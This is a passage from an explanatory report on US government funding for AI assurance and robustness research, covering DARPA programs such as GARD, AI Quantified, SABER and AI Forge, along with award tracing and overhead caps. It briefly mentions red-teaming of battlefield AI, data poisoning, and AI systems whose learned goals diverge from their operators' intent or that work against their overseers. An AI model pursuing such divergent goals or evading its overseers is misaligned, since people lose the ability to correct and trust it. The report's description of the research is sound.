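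It is a stretch to count the challenge as AI safety funding, and it is better to list it separately as AI for security. The teams used AI to make ordinary software safer, and the prizes did not depend on whether the AI itself was robust or aligned. The argument for including it is that AI systems run on ordinary software and attackers also use AI to find flaws, but the same reasoning would count most cybersecurity research as AI safety. The choice matters because $29.5 million is nearly as much as fifteen CLARA awards at the maximum.

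### The Young Faculty Award

The Young Faculty Award is for researchers early in their careers at US universities and nonprofit research institutions. It offers money, mentoring and military contacts, and DARPA (2026) counts more than 500 recipients in 20 years. It covers far more than AI. In June 2026, DARPA chose seven researchers for an extra year of funding. None had AI in their project's title, although one works on defending systems against attacks that deliberately cause faults.

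For the 2026 round, Sweetspot, a contracting database, lists up to $500,000 for two years, another $500,000 for an optional third year, and up to $350,000 for a graduate student who is a "U.S. person". The 2027 call opened on October 20, 2026 with 18 topics and a maximum of $1.225 million, according to Granted's *DARPA & Defense*, a blog by a grant-writing company. The blog gives the effective deadline as November 5, 16 days later.

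A researcher whose nationality excludes them from one DARPA program may be eligible for another. *2026 Young Faculty Award (YFA) Research Announcement (RA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) restricts proposals by citizens of China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. When asked whether CLARA had the same rule against Chinese citizens without a green card, DARPA said it did not.

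### Overhead and the 15% cap

Part of a university's award pays for indirect costs, usually called overhead, such as buildings, electricity, libraries and the staff who handle contracts. Each university negotiates a rate with the government and uses it to calculate how much overhead to add to the direct costs of the research.

Take an award of $1 million and a rate of 60%. Every $1.00 of research comes with $0.60 of overhead, so the award pays for $1 million divided by 1.6, or $625,000 of direct research, and $375,000 of overhead. At 15% it would pay for about $870,000 of research and $130,000 of overhead. (This assumes that the rate applies to all direct costs. In practice universities exclude some, such as large equipment. If $200,000 of the spending were exempt, the 60% rate would leave $700,000 for research.)

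Buildings and staff cost the same under a lower rate, even though it appears to buy 39% more research for the same money. If the true overhead is 60%, $870,000 of research costs the university about $520,000 in overhead, and it has to find roughly $390,000 of that elsewhere. A rich university might do that for a while, but others would turn down awards or cut the support that researchers rely on. Supporters of a cap can fairly reply that universities have little reason to economize when the government covers their overhead, but a single rate for every university doesn't separate waste from real costs.

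In 2025 the Pentagon tried to impose a 15% cap on research cost rates in university grants. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2025) traces the policy to a May 14 memo by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and a June 12 memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. University associations sued. Judge Brian Murphy sharply criticized the policy in a preliminary ruling in July, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Relief* (Murphy, 2025), and noted that the same court had already blocked or struck down three similar caps. On October 10 he set the cap aside as "arbitrary and capricious", according to Bloomberg Law's *Research Universities Defeat DoD Cap on Research Cost Rates* (2025).

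The government appealed on December 9, 2025. Venable's *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* (2026) reports that the same appeals court ruled against a similar cap at the National Institutes of Health in January 2026. On February 10 the government asked to drop its appeal in the Pentagon case, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU), one of the plaintiffs.

The October ruling therefore leaves the 15% cap without legal force, and universities can use their negotiated rates when budgeting for a DARPA award. The government could still try to lower those rates by changing the general rules for federal grants. The law firm Venable expected a pending revision of those rules to address when agencies may depart from negotiated rates.

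## Who received money for AI assurance and robustness

Companies and research institutes lead most of the recent DARPA awards for AI assurance and robustness whose recipients are publicly known. Universities do a lot of the research, but often as a company's partner, and lists of DARPA's direct awards don't include those partners. A university missing from such a list may still have received DARPA money.

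### How to trace an award

DARPA posts many of its award notices on SAM.gov, the government's contracting site. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) reproduces one for a program that tests the security of battlefield AI. The notice lists a $3,888,370 contract (HR001126CE030) with BAE Systems in Merrimack, New Hampshire, dated February 1, 2026.

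Readers can use the number to find a spending record on USAspending, the government's public database of awards, or in a commercial copy of it. HigherGov (2026) lists about $1.6 million obligated on the BAE contract, or 42% of its $3.9 million ceiling. DARPA can commit the rest as the work goes on. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported the full $3.9 million and no obligated sum. That is accurate, but treating the sum of such reports as spending could more than double the real figure.

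USAspending also identifies DARPA's research grants and cooperative agreements by a catalog number, assistance listing 12.910. Searching for this number is a quick way to find universities that DARPA funds directly, but it misses procurement contracts. For example, it would find nothing from SABER. The program's BAA, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), lists the assistance listing as "Not Applicable" because the program offers only procurement contracts and OTs.

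Subcontracted money is harder to trace. If a company wins an award and pays a university to do half the work, the main record lists only the company. Lead recipients are supposed to report their larger subawards, but these reports are patchy, and looking for a press release from the university is often quicker.

DARPA also asks Air Force, Army and Navy research offices to sign and manage awards on its behalf. The acknowledgments in Vanderbilt University's papers from the Assured Autonomy program link contract FA8750-18-C-0089 to DARPA. FA8750 is the code for an Air Force Research Laboratory office in Rome, New York, so a search limited to DARPA's own code, HR0011, would miss the contract.

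University announcements often have the opposite problem, giving a sum but no award number. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*, researchers there and at New York University are working on guarantees of robustness and accuracy for large language models. They want a model to give stable answers when someone rewords a question, handle unfamiliar tasks and resist manipulation. This sounds very much like AI Quantified, DARPA's program on mathematical guarantees for AI, but the announcement doesn't name a program or give each university's share of the $1.8 million.

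The table lists the results of these methods for six programs. The sums are award values, which may be well above what DARPA has obligated. A dash doesn't mean the sum was small.

| Program | Years | Purpose | Lead recipients | University partners | Documented sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | 2017–2021 | AI whose decisions people can understand | Oregon State, UC Berkeley, Raytheon BBN and others | Georgia Tech, MIT and UT Austin, with Raytheon BBN | Oregon State: $6.5 million |
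| Assured Autonomy | From 2018 | Evidence that vehicles with learned components stay safe | Vanderbilt, UC Berkeley and others | UC Santa Cruz, with Berkeley | — |
| GARD | 2020–2024 | Defenses against deceptive inputs | Intel, Two Six Technologies and others | Georgia Tech, with Intel | — |
| AI Quantified | Awards from 2025 | Mathematical guarantees for AI | SRI International, Kitware and others | Possibly Maryland and New York University | Kitware: $3.7 million |
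| SABER | Awards from 2026 | Security testing of battlefield AI | BAE Systems, Kitware and at least one other | — | BAE: $3.9 million; Kitware: $4 million; unnamed recipient: $4.7 million |
| AI Forge | From 2026 | Interpretability, control and robustness | Riverside Research, as administrator | No winners announced | — |

### Explainable AI, Assured Autonomy and GARD

Universities were much more visible in the older programs. They led seven of the eleven teams that built systems for Explainable AI, and Oregon State announced $6.5 million over four years for its own team. The teams designed models that could show users the reasons for a decision, for example by highlighting the part of a photograph that mattered most. In the program's experiments, people generally preferred systems with explanations, but the explanations improved people's performance only on tasks hard enough that they needed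 help.

Assured Autonomy dealt with machines that keep learning or that encounter conditions their designers never tested. In one project, researchers from Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz worked with Boeing on an experimental neural network that used a camera to keep a taxiing aircraft near the center line of a runway. The researchers wrote down what the aircraft had to do, searched a simulator for conditions in which it strayed, and used those cases to retrain the network.

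In April 2020 Intel announced that it and Georgia Tech would lead a team in DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) program. Intel was the prime contractor, so Georgia Tech received its share through Intel, and a total of the university's direct DARPA awards would not include that money. Intel called the project a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort but did not give the exact amount or say how it was split.

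The Intel team started with systems that recognize objects in images and video. Its idea was to check whether their results are coherent. If a system labels an object a car, then a bird for a single frame, then a car again, something is probably wrong with the input.

GARD's most lasting products were tools for testing defenses. Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research worked on a virtual testbed called Armory, a library of attacks and defenses, a set of test photographs and training materials. These are useful because researchers had often tested their own defenses against weak attacks and reported success too early. But GARD did not produce the general guarantee of robustness implied by its name, and AI Quantified has taken up part of that problem.

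### AI Quantified

DARPA issued the broad agency announcement *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* on June 4, 2024. Its stated aim is to understand an AI system's capabilities well enough to guarantee its performance. DARPA wants to use such guarantees in deploying generative AI in the military and in society at large.

The program assigns prediction and testing to different teams. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) explains that some teams develop mathematical theories that predict the outputs of transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Kitware, a software company, builds the system that tests those predictions on full-size models.

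If a theory predicts that a model will answer at least 95% of a certain kind of logistics question correctly, Kitware could test the prediction by generating difficult new questions of that kind. A score below 95% would mean the theory is wrong or doesn't apply to that model. A score of 95% or more would give the theory some support, but the guarantee still wouldn't cover other kinds of questions a soldier might ask.

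Kitware received a $3.7 million contract, HR001125CE017. SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California, won contract HR001125CE020 on May 15, 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). Kitware describes "a large number of performer teams", so there are others. The contracts ending in 018 and 019 may belong to some of them, since two of SABER's contracts have consecutive numbers.

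### SABER

SABER pays for a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to find out how badly an attack could disrupt military systems that rely on AI. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that researchers had already shown that such systems can fail under attack, but mostly in laboratories where they had complete control over the data. DARPA plans two exercises under realistic conditions, one with self-driving ground vehicles and one with helicopter-style drones. Each has four experiments over nine months, starting with a baseline.

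Proposals were due on May 6, 2025, and the earliest known awards date from February 1, 2026. HigherGov counts 51 bids. Besides BAE's, two other awards are traceable. Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract on May 4. GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* lists a third award, worth $4,699,075, without naming the recipient. BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* places the work in New Jersey.

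The three awards total about $12.6 million. Counting its AI Quantified contract, Kitware has $7.7 million from the two programs, more than any other recipient with a documented sum in either.

No university appears as a lead recipient, which is unsurprising given the rules. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the lead organization must be able to store secret data before it gets the award, and its principal investigator should be a US citizen with a security clearance. Universities may join as subcontractors, but DARPA has to approve anything they want to publish, which could keep doctoral students from publishing papers they need to graduate.

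SABER has "robustness" in its name, but it tests the robustness of AI systems and leaves improving it to others, so it belongs under assurance. DARPA told an applicant that the program did not cover making the tested systems more robust, though the red team would share feedback with the people who run them. SABER covers AI that interprets sensor data and excludes generative models such as chatbots. DARPA also told an applicant that ways of attacking an enemy's AI-enabled drones were within scope, so the program may fund offensive as well as defensive research.

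### AI Forge

AI Forge is the program closest to what most people would call AI safety research, and it has no announced winners yet. DARPA and NSF launched it on June 1, 2026, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body whose name now includes "Super Intelligence". The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for such a program.

Its agenda came out of a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies and AI officials from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. In the resulting report, DARPA set out 15 research challenges in three areas:

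- Interpretability means making the behavior and decisions of AI systems understandable to people. The challenges include finding what inside a model caused a decision, and working out why a system failed after a long series of steps.
- Control, as DARPA uses the word, covers ways of building systems that reliably carry out human intent. Many safety researchers use it more narrowly, for keeping a system safe even if it is working against its overseers.
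- Adversarial robustness is the part of robustness that concerns deliberate attacks.

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the request for information released with the report, describes plans for several awards a year for projects of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher", each lasting up to a year. Each university could submit one response, and DARPA received nearly 130.

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers AI Forge. According to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website, Riverside sends the universities' proposals to a governing council, which invites some teams to a pitch day and picks the winners. Riverside then negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. A search of DARPA's direct awards will therefore probably show Riverside but none of the universities it pays.

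The first cycle capped each project at $1.5 million including overhead, half of the $3 million in DARPA's original range. At an overhead rate of 60%, that leaves about $940,000 for salaries, tuition and other direct costs. But universities were told to leave cloud computing out of the main cost estimate, and the program plans to give them access to frontier models and large-scale computing. For an academic group that can't afford to run experiments on the largest models, that access could be worth more than the money.

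The terms suit universities better than SABER's do. The work is fundamental research, and DARPA wants the results released under permissive open-source licenses. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, though other foreign researchers can take part with approval. Proposals are limited to five pages, and each university may submit only one per cycle, so a large computer science department must first choose among its own researchers' proposals.

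GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions, including MIT, Carnegie Mellon, West Point and Capitol Technology University. They are members of the program's forum, so the list doesn't show who received money. In August 2026 the same page showed no active projects, and DARPA doesn't appear to have announced any since.

GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second cycle, down from 15, and a fourth research area, assurance. One of the two assurance challenges is how to verify scientific results from AI systems that know more than human experts, which DARPA had previously put under interpretability.

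### Whether this counts as safety research

DARPA's own language supports the view that these programs serve military reliability and leave alignment aside. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* describes trustworthy technology as technology that operates reliably, deals appropriately with people and meets national security needs. That description doesn't require anyone to ask whether a system has the right goals. SABER fits it well, because a drone that still finds its target under attack is a success for the program, whether or not the target is the right one.

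Soheil Feizi, one of the Maryland researchers, thinks the methods apply elsewhere and says the work on language models could benefit healthcare, finance and education. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, argues more broadly that both companies and government need research on how to evaluate AI systems and understand their unexpected behavior. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, welcomes the program as a way to get alignment research into military use.

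How well the methods carry over to civilian AI depends on the program. The case is strongest for AI Forge, because its researchers are supposed to work with frontier models similar to those the public uses, and anyone should be able to use the results. DARPA's report also discusses alignment directly, including training objectives that don't capture what people wanted and systems whose learned goals diverge from their operators' intent. If a university finds a reliable way to detect such a goal inside a model, the method would be useful for civilian models too, even though the military funded it.

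The case for counting AI Quantified as safety research is weaker, because a guarantee that a system meets a requirement doesn't show that the requirement was the right one. The case for SABER is weaker still, because it tests particular kinds of military hardware and DARPA controls what its researchers publish.

A harder objection, which better methods won't remove, is that DARPA defines control in terms of human intent, and in a military system the intent that counts is the operator's. A weapon that does exactly what its operator wants is aligned in the technical sense but no safer for the people it is aimed at. Someone who thinks AI safety is about keeping control of powerful systems can reasonably count AI Forge as AI safety work, but anyone who thinks it is about reducing harm to everyone has good reason to hesitate.

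NSF launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023 with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, with a planned budget of $20 million. The program funded academic research on learning systems that remain safe in conditions their designers didn't anticipate, and it didn't require the research to have a military use. NSF announced $10.9 million for the first round in October 2023, about 2% of its annual spending on AI research.

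NSF's round was a little less than the combined $12.6 million of SABER's three known awards, but SABER's money went to contractors. AI Forge would have to fund about seven projects at its first-cycle cap to match NSF's round, and DARPA has promised only "several" a year.
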